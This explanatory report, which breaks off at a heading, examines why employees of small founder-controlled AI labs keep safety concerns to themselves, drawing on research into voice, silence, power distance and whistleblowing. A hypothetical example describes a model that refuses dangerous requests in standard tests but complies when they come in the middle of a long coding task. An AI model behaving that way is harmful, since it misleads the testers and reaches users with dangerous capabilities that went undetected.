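# Why safety concerns go unvoiced in small founder-dominated AI organizations

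## What voice, silence and power distance mean, and which AI organizations are in question

Organizational researchers use "voice" to describe what people at work do when they choose to tell someone with more power about a problem, a doubt or an idea, and "silence" when they knowingly withhold a concern they think matters. *Voice Echoes*, a review of what happens after employees speak (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025), traces the field to Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 counted almost any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs as voice, including public protest. Later researchers narrowed the word to what employees say to people inside their own organization.

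Silence in AI companies matters for safety because the people who train and test a system are often the first to see that it could cause serious harm, and for a while they may be the only ones. Safety concerns include worries about such harm, about how a company builds, releases or controls the system, and about who will end up controlling it. If the people with these concerns keep them to themselves, outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about. There are reasons to expect more silence where a few founders and funders hold most of the power, but hardly anyone has studied small AI organizations directly. Most of the evidence comes from other industries and from AI companies that have grown large.

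### The organizations in question

This report covers AI organizations that have few staff, founder control and a dominant funder. Founder control means that the founders can decide alone, through votes, board seats, the power to hire and fire, or personal authority. A dominant funder is a donor or investor whose withdrawal would end or cripple the organization. These organizations work fast and depend on technical judgments that few outsiders could check.

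The example lab is an invented company with two founders and thirteen employees. One funder supplies 80 per cent of its money. Its board consists of both founders and the funder's representative. The founders can outvote the funder two to one, but the funder can withdraw. If the lab spent its money evenly on its fifteen people, the remaining 20 per cent would pay for three of them. So the founders have a strong reason to listen to the funder. Nothing in this structure gives the founders or the funder a comparable reason to listen to an employee, and no board member is independent of both the founders and the funder.

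Fast work now involves AI agents as well as long hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic, the large company that makes the Claude models, were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. If the example lab ran at the same ratio, its thirteen employees would be responsible for as many hours of agent work as seventy-eight people could work in the same period. Only one person, or nobody, might see a danger in that output.

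OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which supply most of the well-known cases, are no longer small. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. Anthropic's registration filing, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), lists about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, some 350 times as many as the example lab has. xAI is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which was days away from a stock market listing when Dina (2026) wrote *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list*.

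A case from one of these companies can show, for example, that a certain contract or a founder's standing kept people quiet, but not how common this is among labs of fifteen people. A guess based on such cases could be too high or too low. An employee at the example lab can walk over to a founder's desk, with no layers of management in between, but has almost nobody else to go to.

### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

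An engineer at the example lab exercises voice when she tells a founder, unprompted, that the safety tests for the new model are too easy. If she believes this but doesn't mention it at the release meeting, that is silence. A colleague at the same meeting who says nothing because he has never looked at the tests is not silent in this sense, since he has no concern to withhold.

Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003) argued in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs* that silence is not simply the opposite of voice, and Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) later found in *Distinguishing voice and silence at work* that the two have largely different causes. The same person can speak freely about the product roadmap and stay silent about the one thing that frightens her.

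Researchers distinguish suggestions for improvement (promotive voice) from warnings that something is or could be harmful (prohibitive voice). Most safety concerns are warnings. Nieberle and Fladerer explain that a warning may carry more risk for the speaker because it can put the listener on the defensive and hide the speaker's good intention. A founder who enjoys hearing ideas for the next model may be much less pleased to hear that the current one is unsafe, so a founder's openness to suggestions is weak evidence that warnings are welcome.

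Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organization, usually bypassing one's own superior. An engineer blows the whistle if she sends her test results to a regulator after the founders tell her to drop the matter. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational dissidence*, modelled this as a process in which members who believe they have evidence of wrongdoing decide what to do, and the organization's authorities react.

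Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence*, a digest of a 2023 review by the management scholar Elizabeth Morrison, reports that the review's definition of voice excludes external whistleblowing, and that Morrison considers the raising of ethical problems the field's biggest blind spot. The standard questionnaires have no questions about reporting misconduct or fraud. This limits how far the research applies to AI safety, because much of it measures whether employees offer helpful ideas, and an employee who thinks the company is about to release something dangerous is in a different position.

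### Three motives for silence

Van Dyne and colleagues sorted silence by the reason behind it.

Acquiescent silence comes from resignation. A researcher at the example lab objected to the last two releases, saw nothing change, and so says nothing about the next one.

Defensive silence means keeping quiet out of fear, to protect oneself. For example, an engineer whose visa depends on his job says nothing because either founder could fire him immediately.

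Prosocial silence means withholding a concern to protect other people. A tester may not report a fault because it is in a friend's code, or because a written warning might scare off the funder and put her twelve fellow employees out of work. The term "prosocial" makes this sound a little better than it is when the concern is about safety, because protecting colleagues leaves people outside the lab at risk.

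These silences all look the same to an observer. Van Dyne and colleagues proposed that observers misjudge the motives for silence more often than the motives for voice, because a speaker at least gives the listener words to interpret. A founder in a quiet release meeting may be seeing agreement, despair, fear or loyalty. The remedies also differ, so a promise not to punish anyone might help the engineer with the visa but would do little for the researcher who has given up.

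The 2003 paper proposed a framework and propositions but did not test them. *International differences in employee silence motives* (Knoll et al., 2021) provided some of the missing measurements, using a survey of 8,222 people in 33 countries. It found that a questionnaire could reliably distinguish resignation, fear, prosocial motives and a fourth, selfish motive, as when someone withholds knowledge for personal advantage.

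### Organizational silence

Motives for silence belong to individuals, but silence is sometimes so widespread that it is a property of the organization. In the example lab, all thirteen employees doubt the release date and say so to one another over lunch, but none of them tells a founder. Morrison and Milliken (2000) described this collective phenomenon in *Organizational silence*, and their model of how it arises is still the usual starting point.

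Morrison and Milliken's *Sounds of Silence*, a plainer account of the same ideas, starts with top managers. Like most people, managers dislike bad news about themselves, and they find it less accurate and more threatening when it comes from subordinates. Many also hold unstated beliefs that employees are self-interested and untrustworthy, that management knows best, and that agreement is healthy and dissent should be avoided. Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves and build few channels for upward communication. They show annoyance at unwelcome news, and when they want an opinion, they ask someone likely to agree with them.

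Employees then discuss the centralized decisions and irritated reactions they have seen, and conclude together that speaking up is dangerous, pointless, or both. They can reach this conclusion without good evidence, as when someone dissents, later misses a promotion for unrelated reasons, and coworkers assume the two are connected. Management may mistake the resulting silence for consensus. Employees who feel shut out may also become less committed, which seems to confirm the low opinion managers already had of them.

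Several of the conditions that Morrison and Milliken linked to silence fit the fifteen-person example lab rather well. They thought that the beliefs behind silence harden when the same people stay at the top for a long time, as founders tend to. They also thought that a shared sense that speaking up is dangerous forms more easily among people who resemble one another, depend on one another's work and talk constantly, which describes a small lab better than a large company. However, they expected more silence in tall hierarchies, where top managers rarely meet junior staff, and the example lab has almost no hierarchy.

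The model is a theory, and the figures offered alongside it are limited evidence for it. In a trade magazine's survey of 845 line managers, only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly. Among working MBA students whom Morrison and Milliken interviewed, 85 per cent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern at work. These figures suggest that silence is common, but not whether managers' beliefs and centralized decisions cause it.

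### Psychological safety

In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), the organizational psychologist Amy Edmondson defined psychological safety as a belief shared by team members that the team is safe for interpersonal risks. At the example lab, a new hire who says "I don't understand why we trust this test" without expecting mockery or punishment is relying on psychological safety.

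A friendly, close-knit team can still be a hard place to disagree because its members value their closeness. Small labs of people who believe in the same project are often close-knit.

Even in a candid culture, some groups may speak up less than others. In *Speaking up, falling silent*, Einola, Hekkala and Nordbäck (2026) followed a newly established technology company for six years. The company had a candid, speak-up climate and left people to manage themselves, and some roles were much more clearly defined than others. Voice became unevenly spread between occupational groups that were cut off from each other and sharply divided by gender, and people came to share beliefs about whose knowledge counted. This in-depth study covers only one company, which was not an AI lab, but it is about the nearest recent evidence to a young one. It is a caution against asking founders whether their people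 feel free to speak, since some probably do and others may not.

### Power distance

Power distance is the extent to which people with less power expect and accept that others have much more. A junior researcher at the example lab shows high power distance if she finds it natural that the founders set the release date without asking anyone who ran the tests. Power distance is different from founder control, which is what the founders are able to do.

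The term "power distance" comes from the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, who analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires from IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries. In his essay for BBVA OpenMind, *The concept of culture*, Hofstede recalls that he first tried to compare individuals, but the answers made sense only when he compared national averages. A power distance score therefore describes a country, and Hofstede calls it a common error to apply such scores to individuals. In a second project, he found that organizations within a country differ mainly in their practices and only a little in their values, so they need separate measures. The units in that project had between 60 and 2,500 people, so even the smallest was four times the size of the example lab.

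A lab of fifteen people has no power distance score, and the founders' nationality is no substitute for one. The term can still describe what people in a given lab expect, as long as nobody mistakes the description for a measurement. According to Hofstede's essay, founders and early members create an organization's culture, usually without meaning to. This bears directly on small labs such as the example lab, where all of those people still work.

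Knoll et al. related the silence motives they studied to a separate set of national culture scores. Psych Safety reports that where power distance was higher, people described more resigned silence and more prosocial silence, but no more silence from fear. This finding is also about countries, but it counts against the assumption that unequal power keeps people quiet mainly by frightening them.

### The path of a concern

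Several steps separate a danger from a decision about it, and a concern can stop at any of them. Suppose the example lab plans to release a model on Friday.

1. **Noticed.** On Tuesday an engineer finds that the model refuses dangerous requests in the standard tests but complies when the same request arrives in the middle of a long coding task. Had she not tried this, the lab would have been ignorant, and nobody would have been silent.
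2. **Judged serious.** She has to decide whether she has found a danger or a quirk. Strictly, silence cannot enter yet, because it requires a concern that she thinks matters. In practice the border leaks. Someone who expects speaking to be costly or useless has a motive to conclude that the result was probably noise.
3. **Spoken.** She tells a founder, or she does not. This is where silence in the strict sense begins, for any of the motives above.
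4. **Heard.** The founder may take the point or put it down to nerves. If she told a senior colleague instead, that colleague now has a choice of his own, and the concern can die with him although she did speak.
5. **Acted on.** The founders postpone the release, order more tests, or give her a reason for going ahead. If none of this happens, she must decide whether to raise it again on Thursday, and silence has a second chance to enter, this time as resignation.

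Studies often don't distinguish between the last two steps. Nieberle and Fladerer complain that researchers use "endorsement" as an umbrella term for quite different responses by managers. The difference matters greatly for safety concerns, because a founder can sincerely thank an engineer for raising one and still release the model.

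## How an employee decides whether to speak

On Tuesday, the engineer at the example lab found that the new model, due for release on Friday, complies with dangerous requests in the middle of a long coding task. She has decided that the problem is serious, but not whether to tell a founder. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, compared this kind of choice to a calculation of expected gains and losses, then explained why the comparison is incomplete. The calculation is still a good place to start because it shows how someone can care a great deal about a danger and sensibly keep quiet.

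### Weighing the gain against the penalty

In this calculation the engineer speaks when p × b is greater than r × c.

- p is the chance that speaking changes the decision.
- b is how much she values the change.
- r is the chance that she pays a penalty for speaking.
- c is how bad that penalty would be for her.

An employee has to measure the benefit of speaking and the harm to herself on the same scale, based on her own values. Suppose she sees a 5% chance that the founders will postpone the release if she warns them, and values a postponement at 100. She sees a 20% chance that they will hold the warning against her, and puts that loss at 50. Speaking then has an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 10, so she says nothing, even though she thinks postponing the release matters twice as much as the harm to her.

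| What changes | Expected gain (p × b) | Expected cost (r × c) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | She stays silent |
| A credible promise not to punish halves r | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | A tie |
| A record of acting on warnings doubles p | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | A tie |
| Both | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | She speaks |

With these numbers, neither improvement alone is enough to get the employee to speak. A founder who makes one of them in good faith and still hears nothing could easily conclude that nobody is worried.

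The value of b reflects how heavily the harm to people outside the lab weighs in her decision this week. She would bear the whole penalty for speaking herself, while strangers would receive most of the benefit and never learn her name. If b instead covered the total harm to everyone outside the lab, it would be far larger than 100 for a real catastrophe. At b = 1,000 the expected gain is already 50, and she speaks without any help from the founders.

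People give some weight to harm to strangers when they decide whether to speak. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample of 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers, across 15 industries. It found moral motives in at least 26 cases and financial motives in only eight. Because all 30 people spoke, the cases don't show how much weight their silent colleagues gave to the same harm.

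### Doubt, fear and habit

The comparison assumes the engineer is right about the danger. If she is only partly sure, she has to multiply the gain by her confidence. In the last row of the table, she speaks because 10 is more than 5. If she sees only a 50% chance that the danger is real, the gain falls to 5 and she is back to a tie. With any less confidence she stays silent, even if the founders have made both improvements.

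This much doubt is normal for AI risks. A mechanic can show someone a cracked part, but the engineer has only a few transcripts of odd behaviour, and the harm she fears depends on what users later do with the model. The founders can reply that the model passed the standard tests, which is hard for one employee to rebut by Friday. The reply is still weak, because tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot confirm that there is none. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) quotes this point from a report written for the US government.

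An employee who raises a concern may suffer more if she is wrong than if she is right, since a false alarm delays a release needlessly and people remember who raised it. But the lab loses far less by spending an hour checking her result than by releasing a dangerous model, so it should want to hear doubts that she has good personal reasons to keep to herself.

Fear distorts the engineer's estimates. Milliken and colleagues cite research in which people in a strongly negative mood more easily recalled information that matched it, which could lead them to overestimate the likelihood of bad outcomes. If fear raises the engineer's estimate of r from 0.2 to 0.4, the expected loss from speaking doubles to 20, even though the founders would react no differently.

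Then there is habit. Many people never get as far as a comparison, because they already have rules about what one does not say to a boss. James Detert and Amy Edmondson called these rules implicit voice theories in their 2011 paper of that name. They are beliefs, which people rarely examine, about when speaking to someone in authority is risky or improper. Detert and Edmondson identified five:

- The boss helped to create the present way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally.
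- Nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should embarrass the boss in front of others.
- Speaking up damages careers.

Across four studies, Detert and Edmondson found that these beliefs helped explain silence even after accounting for other known influences. People bring such beliefs from earlier jobs, and perhaps from school and family, so a new hire at the example lab may censor herself even if the founders have never punished anyone. Inviting her to raise concerns will not do much to change a belief she learned ten years ago.

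The rule that employees need data and a solution before they speak up is particularly bad for AI safety. Suppose an engineer has noticed an anomaly but has no fix. If she waits until she has both, the model will already be released. In a small lab, she may also be right that her boss will take criticism personally, since the founder she needs to tell may have designed what she is criticizing.

The comparison also leaves out the harm that staying silent often does to the employee. One man at a financial services firm told Milliken's team that he had felt a "moral imperative to act, but in the end, I did nothing." If the engineer expects to feel like that for years, she has another reason to speak.

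### What forty employees kept back

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees to learn what people think about when they decide to stay silent. They recruited the participants from four part-time MBA classes at a large urban university, offering a raffle for a restaurant voucher. The participants worked in consulting, financial services, new media, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries, and had been in their jobs for four years on average. Each interview lasted 25 to 45 minutes. Two participants asked the interviewers not to record them.

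Of the 40 people interviewed, 34 (85 per cent) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a superior even though they thought it important. Morrison and Milliken gave the same percentage for working MBA students, apparently from the same interviews. Only about half of the 40 generally felt comfortable raising problems with those above them. Nearly a quarter said flatly that they did not, and the rest could speak only to certain people or about certain issues, usually a task or project rather than the wider organization.

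The most common issue people had kept quiet about was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (15 people), followed by problems with how the organization worked or ideas for improving it (14). Eleven had kept quiet about pay, and nine about company policies or decisions they disagreed with. Eight had not raised personal career concerns, eight ethical or fairness issues, seven harassment or abuse, and six a conflict with a coworker.

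Most people gave more than one reason.

| Reason for staying silent | People, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 13 |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 12 |
| A hierarchical structure or unsupportive culture | 12 |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| A feeling that speaking would change nothing | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 9 |
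| Concern about harming someone else | 8 |
| An unsupportive or distant supervisor | 8 |

The counts for many of these reasons differ by a single person, so their order means little. Much of the fear was social. A woman at a consulting firm said her question was "will I become an outcast in the family?" and that she was not worried about promotion.

Milliken and colleagues speculated about how being labeled a troublemaker could do so much damage. Once coworkers see someone that way, they hear her ordinary questions as attempts to cause trouble. She loses credibility, then the informal relationships that give her information and help, and then the ability to do her job well. If they are right, part of the penalty for speaking today is that p will be lower every time she speaks in future, which gives her a reason to save her credibility for a more serious concern.

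The study was small, and its participants were fairly young and inexperienced. They were recalling past events, and they had volunteered for a study that the researchers described as being about speaking to superiors, which may have attracted people with relevant experiences to report. The researchers expected vanity to make participants underreport their silence, because MBA students probably like to think of themselves as people who speak up. "At least once" is also a low bar, since someone who withheld a single complaint about pay in four years counts among the 34.

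The larger problem in applying the interviews to AI safety is that few of the issues they cover resemble a danger to the public. A person who keeps quiet about a lazy coworker might behave quite differently about a model that could hurt people. The interviews are good evidence of the kinds of consequences employees worry about, but poor evidence of how often anyone hides a safety concern.

### Fear and futility

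In the comparison, raising p and lowering r are interchangeable ways to get the engineer to speak. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan give a reason to doubt this. They found that voice depends more on the expectation of making a difference, while silence depends more on psychological safety.

UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* explains that people speak up when they see signs that they can bring about change, and withhold their views to avoid harm when they see signs of danger. The two behaviours are only weakly correlated, so the number of suggestions founders receive is a poor measure of whether people feel free to speak.

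Other evidence, however, suggests that expected impact matters for silence as well as for voice. In *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, Rosen cites a 2022 meta-analysis of employee silence by Hao and colleagues as evidence that people may stay silent more often from apathy, because they expect nothing to change, than from fear.

These findings are compatible, because a motive can be common without predicting behaviour well. Suppose all thirteen employees at the example lab think the founders won't listen. This shared sense of futility cannot explain why some withhold more than others, but differences in how safe they feel might.

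Whether fear or futility keeps more employees silent depends partly on what counts as fear. In Milliken's interviews, ten people cited futility and nine cited fear of retaliation, but fear is well ahead if it includes fear of being labelled or of damaging a relationship. Beri and Baker's study of whistleblowers doesn't settle the question either. Fear of retaliation was a deterrent in 43 to 83 per cent of the cases, doubt that anyone would act in 40 to 83 per cent, and the loss of social standing in 47 to 77 per cent. The lower figures count only the clear cases, and the upper figures add every unclear one. These whistleblowers overcame the deterrents, and they were mostly in very large organizations, with a median of about 38,000 employees.

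The two motives may also have a common cause. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, and found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. This fits the comparison because someone with little power has less chance of changing a decision, which lowers p, and less protection if the decision-maker resents the attempt, which raises r.

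In one respect, futility is harder to overcome than fear of a penalty. Even a tiny chance of stopping the release is reason enough for the engineer to speak if she believes that no penalty will follow. But if she believes that she cannot stop it, no promise of safety will persuade her, because her expected gain is zero at any value of r. She might still speak for other reasons, such as to clear her conscience or leave a record.

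### When several people know

Often the engineer wouldn't be the only witness, and each witness could hope that somebody else would speak first. Of the 34 people in Milliken's study who had held something back, 26 indicated that colleagues knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it too.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Each witness decides whether to speak without knowing what the others will do. If at least one speaks, every witness gains b. Anyone who speaks loses c, which is now a certain loss rather than a penalty that might follow.

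If c is less than b, a lone witness speaks. With more witnesses, each has some reason to wait. Diekmann looked for an equilibrium in which all n witnesses behave alike and none could do better by changing course. It requires each witness to be indifferent between speaking and waiting:

1. A witness who speaks gets b − c for certain.
2. A witness who waits gets b unless all the others stay silent too. If each stays silent with probability s, all n − 1 others do so with probability s^(n−1).
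3. The two options are equally good when s^(n−1) = c/b, so s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
4. The chance that all n witnesses stay silent is s^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

When speaking costs half of what it gains, so that c/b = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Witnesses | Chance that any one of them speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 13 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
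| 100 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

A lone witness is certain to give a warning. With two witnesses, the chance that anyone speaks falls to 0.75, and with a hundred it falls to about 0.50, because each witness relies more heavily on the others. A small company therefore has an advantage only when few of its employees know about the problem. If all thirteen employees of the example lab know, the chance that nobody speaks is 0.47, nearly as high as with a hundred witnesses.

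The advantage is also easy to lose. In a lab with three witnesses, a founder who hears an anonymous complaint can probably guess who made it, which makes speaking up riskier. If that raised c/b from 0.5 to 0.63, three witnesses would be as likely to all stay silent as a hundred witnesses with c/b at 0.5.

Experiments only partly support the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith tested it in the laboratory in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017). As predicted, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. The theory also predicts that larger groups will more often have no volunteer at all, but this outcome became rarer as groups grew. People's choices are partly random, so in a big enough group somebody usually acts. A founder who expects someone to speak up because the lab is small is therefore relying on the less certain of the theory's two predictions.

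Unlike the witnesses in Diekmann's game, real ones can also talk to each other. If the three agree that one of them will tell the founders, or if that is plainly one person's job, nobody has to guess whether someone else will speak. Going together may spread the burden, and three people with the same worry are harder to dismiss than one. In the game, one voice is also enough, which isn't true when p is 0.05.

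### What is known about AI staff

Very little of this research involved people who build AI. The report that Perrigo described in 2024 is an early exception, though now dated. The US State Department commissioned it from the company Gladstone AI, whose staff spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Some lab employees privately shared worries about a lax approach to safety, weak containment and poor security.

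Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of the interviewees were wrestling with the likelihood that they would lose influence over later decisions if they went public. An employee who reasons this way is saving her credibility for later, and she can be sincere. The same reasoning can also justify silence indefinitely, because there is always a later decision. The interviews show that some people reasoned this way about public whistleblowing, but not how many did or how many had already told their own managers.

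More recent reporting suggests that the worry persists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who see the gap between AI's power and human control widening dangerously fast. This too shows concern but doesn't measure how often employees stay silent, since someone who talks to a reporter may well have spoken up at work first.

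In a Movchan Agency survey of AI workers, 82 per cent said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54 per cent had done so more than once (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42 per cent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 per cent cited fear of losing equity.

The headline overstates what the survey asked. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so someone who doubted a sales claim would count. The 82 per cent figure is also close to the 85 per cent in Milliken's study, which was not about AI, and both figures include anyone who had stayed silent even once. The survey comes from a commercial agency, and "AI workers" is a much wider group than the staff of labs that train advanced models. Relying on its percentages would be unwise without checking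 who answered and how the agency found them.

An anonymous survey by Coventry University and the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who raise concerns, may provide better evidence. It asks employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about barriers to speaking up, the channels they could use, and how their companies evaluate concerns. None of these companies is small, so the findings may not apply to small organizations. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public as of early December 2026.

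Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures, and another expected subtle, indirect consequences from using them rather than dismissal. These worries are close to the social fear in Milliken's interviews. But AIWI campaigns for better protections, and people who agree to talk to such a group may be more worried than their colleagues.

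*What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from the nonprofit AIWI, covers six named people and 16 anonymous disclosures from AI and large technology companies. All six named people tried internal channels before going outside. Because the collection consists of disclosures, it leaves out everyone who decided not to speak.

The organizations closest in size to the example lab are probably small AI safety research groups. An independent researcher has invited interns and junior staff at such groups to complete a four-minute survey on whether the prestige of senior colleagues makes them hold back questions and criticism. So far this is only a call for responses, with no findings.

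Even a good survey could miss some concerns that employees keep to themselves. In *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, Tamme and colleagues (2026) studied a global consulting firm where employees filled in a short survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI voice interviewer. In 20 to 41 per cent of 44 sessions, depending on what counted as a favourable rating, an employee rated something favourably and then voiced a substantive concern about the firm. Employees also softened their concerns and limited how far they went. If the founder of the example lab sends its thirteen employees a rating form, he or she should expect reassuring scores from some worried people, especially since they all know that one unhappy answer out of thirteen is easy to trace.

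## How a founder's power affects what others say

An engineer guesses whether a warning would work, and how it might hurt her, mostly by watching the founders. She sees who talks in meetings, whose questions get answers, and how the mood changes when somebody brings bad news. So a founder can discourage her from speaking up without threatening anyone or even noticing.

### From feeling powerful to a worse decision

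Tost, Gino and Larrick (2013), in *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, proposed that leaders who feel powerful talk more, and that their teammates take this as a sign that the leader doesn't value their views and so contribute less. In their account, the team then decides without facts that only one member knew. Three experiments supported this, but the results should be read with caution because a Harvard investigation later found falsified data in other papers by Francesca Gino, who denies misconduct.

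In the first experiment, 106 students in 20 teams played a computer simulation of an Everest expedition. Each team had a leader, a physician, a photographer, an environmentalist and a marathon runner. Over six rounds, the members received different information about weather, health and supplies, chose how much of it to share, and decided together whether to keep climbing. The day before, half of the leaders wrote a few sentences about a time they had power over someone and how that experience could help them lead the team. The other leaders wrote nothing.

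In the second experiment, 48 teams of three tried to solve a murder. Everyone had the same 45 clues, but the researchers divided eight more among the members so that nobody was likely to identify the murderer alone. One person in each team wrote about either having power or a trip to the supermarket. In half the teams, that person also wore a name tag reading "LEADER".

The third experiment asked 38 teams of four to choose a chief financial officer. The best candidate looked bad on the information everyone shared, and the candidate's strengths emerged only if team members pooled what they knew. Half of the leaders read an extra note telling them that every member had something unique to contribute and that hearing everyone's views could be critical.

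| Experiment | Equal share of talking | Leader's share: ordinary / feeling powerful | Team result: ordinary / feeling powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everest | 20% | 19% / 33% | 76% / 59% of goals reached |
| Murder, with "LEADER" tag | 33% | 33% / 42% | 75% / 25% of teams correct |
| Murder, without tag | 33% | 34% / 36% | 55% / 62% of teams correct |
| Hiring, no note | 25% | 24% / 35% | 56% / 0% of teams correct |
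| Hiring, with note | 25% | 26% / 28% | 50% / 60% of teams correct |

Formal leaders talked more than their teammates only when they had been made to feel powerful by writing about power. Other leaders took almost exactly an equal share of the conversation. People who had written about power but had no formal title struck their teammates as slightly more autocratic, yet they got hardly any extra time to speak. Tost and colleagues concluded that a person can dominate a team only if the team allows it, and that teams allow it because of the person's formal position.

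On a seven-point scale of autocratic behaviour, leaders who had written about power scored 1.66 on average, against 1.35 for the others. Both averages were low, and a founder who scored 1.66 would probably seem like a considerate boss.

In a one-hour release meeting at the example lab, each of the fifteen people would get four minutes if they split the time equally. If one founder talks for twenty minutes, the others have less than three minutes each. The engineer would need most of that time just to explain why a model that passed the standard tests can still fail in the middle of a long coding task.

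### How far to trust the experiments

The investigation of Gino began after the behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada alerted Harvard to evidence of fraud in four studies (Simmons, 2024, *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*). Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. A federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims against the university in November 2026 without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked the judge to reconsider one of those claims.

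The paper on powerful leaders was not among the work that Data Colada reported to Harvard. However, according to Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators recorded the source of the data in their joint papers, she collected the data for all three experiments. Both of her co-authors on the paper responded to the website's request for information, but its organizers did not vet any answers. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments or shown that the data are false.

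Even if the data are sound, the experiments were small. In the hiring task without the note, nine teams had a leader who felt powerful and nine did not. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. For correct answers, the p-value was 0.048 for the name tag and 0.08 for the note. The note would be an easy remedy if it worked, but a founder shouldn't rely on it yet.

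The evidence for the middle of the causal chain is weaker than the evidence for its ends. The researchers controlled which leaders felt powerful, but not how much anyone talked or how open the leader seemed. Teams with talkative leaders reported less openness, but something else could have caused both. The talking times were also participants' estimates, since nobody recorded the conversations.

The writing exercise, in which participants recall an experience of power, is also open to doubt. Calin-Jageman and colleagues used the same kind of exercise when they tried to repeat a finding that feeling powerful improves motor skill, and found little or no effect among 603 people. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of retrieval moderates the effects of power*, found that the effects of recalling power could shrink or even reverse, depending on how easily the memory came to mind. These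 doubts weaken the experiments, but they matter less for the claim about founders, who actually hold power.

Some of the evidence does not depend on Gino's data. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies in which people with more power took less advice because they were more confident in their own judgment. Neither mood nor a failure to take other people's perspective explained the result.

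There is independent evidence that powerful people discount what they hear, which affects a concern after someone has voiced it. The evidence that a leader's feeling of power makes other people say less is much weaker. If overconfidence is the problem, one sensible response is for managers to routinely ask themselves whether others might have a different opinion, as UNC Executive Development suggests. A founder could easily do this before a release meeting.

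### Hierarchy in the Himalayas

Members of a mountaineering expedition can die if nobody speaks up. *Hierarchical Cultural Values Predict Success and Mortality in High-Stakes Teams* (Anicich, Swaab and Galinsky, 2015) analysed records of 30,625 climbers from 56 countries on 5,104 Himalayan expeditions. Expeditions from countries whose cultures are more accepting of hierarchy got more climbers to the summit but also had more deaths.

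Anicich and colleagues attributed both results to what happens inside a group. Clear ranks help climbers coordinate, but a junior climber who notices a change in the weather may leave the decision to the leader. Consistent with this, the pattern appeared in group expeditions but not among solo climbers, who have nobody to defer to. The researchers also surveyed expert climbers from 27 countries, who expected a hierarchical team to coordinate better but to have less psychological safety and share less information.

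*The collective vs individual nature of mountaineering*, a network analysis of climbing, points to age, experience, oxygen use, expedition length and the number of sherpas as other factors in who reaches a summit. Countries may differ in all of these, and in how much risk their climbers accept. Anicich and colleagues adjusted for risk preferences, the environment, and characteristics of the expeditions and countries, and the pattern remained. National wealth or daring alone does not easily explain the comparison with solo climbers either. But solo climbers differ from people who join expeditions, and no one recorded what the climbers said to each other.

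Like Hofstede's scores, these describe countries, so the study is suggestive about power distance but a poor guide to any single expedition.

The result is still useful because hierarchy had both benefits and costs. A lab where everyone follows the founders might release good models sooner but also have more accidents, and for a while the founders would see only the good releases. In *The Myth of the Flat Start-up* (2022), Saerom Lee found a milder trade-off among young video game companies. Those with more layers of management tended to have less creative success but more commercial success.

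### Telling the founder what the founder already thinks

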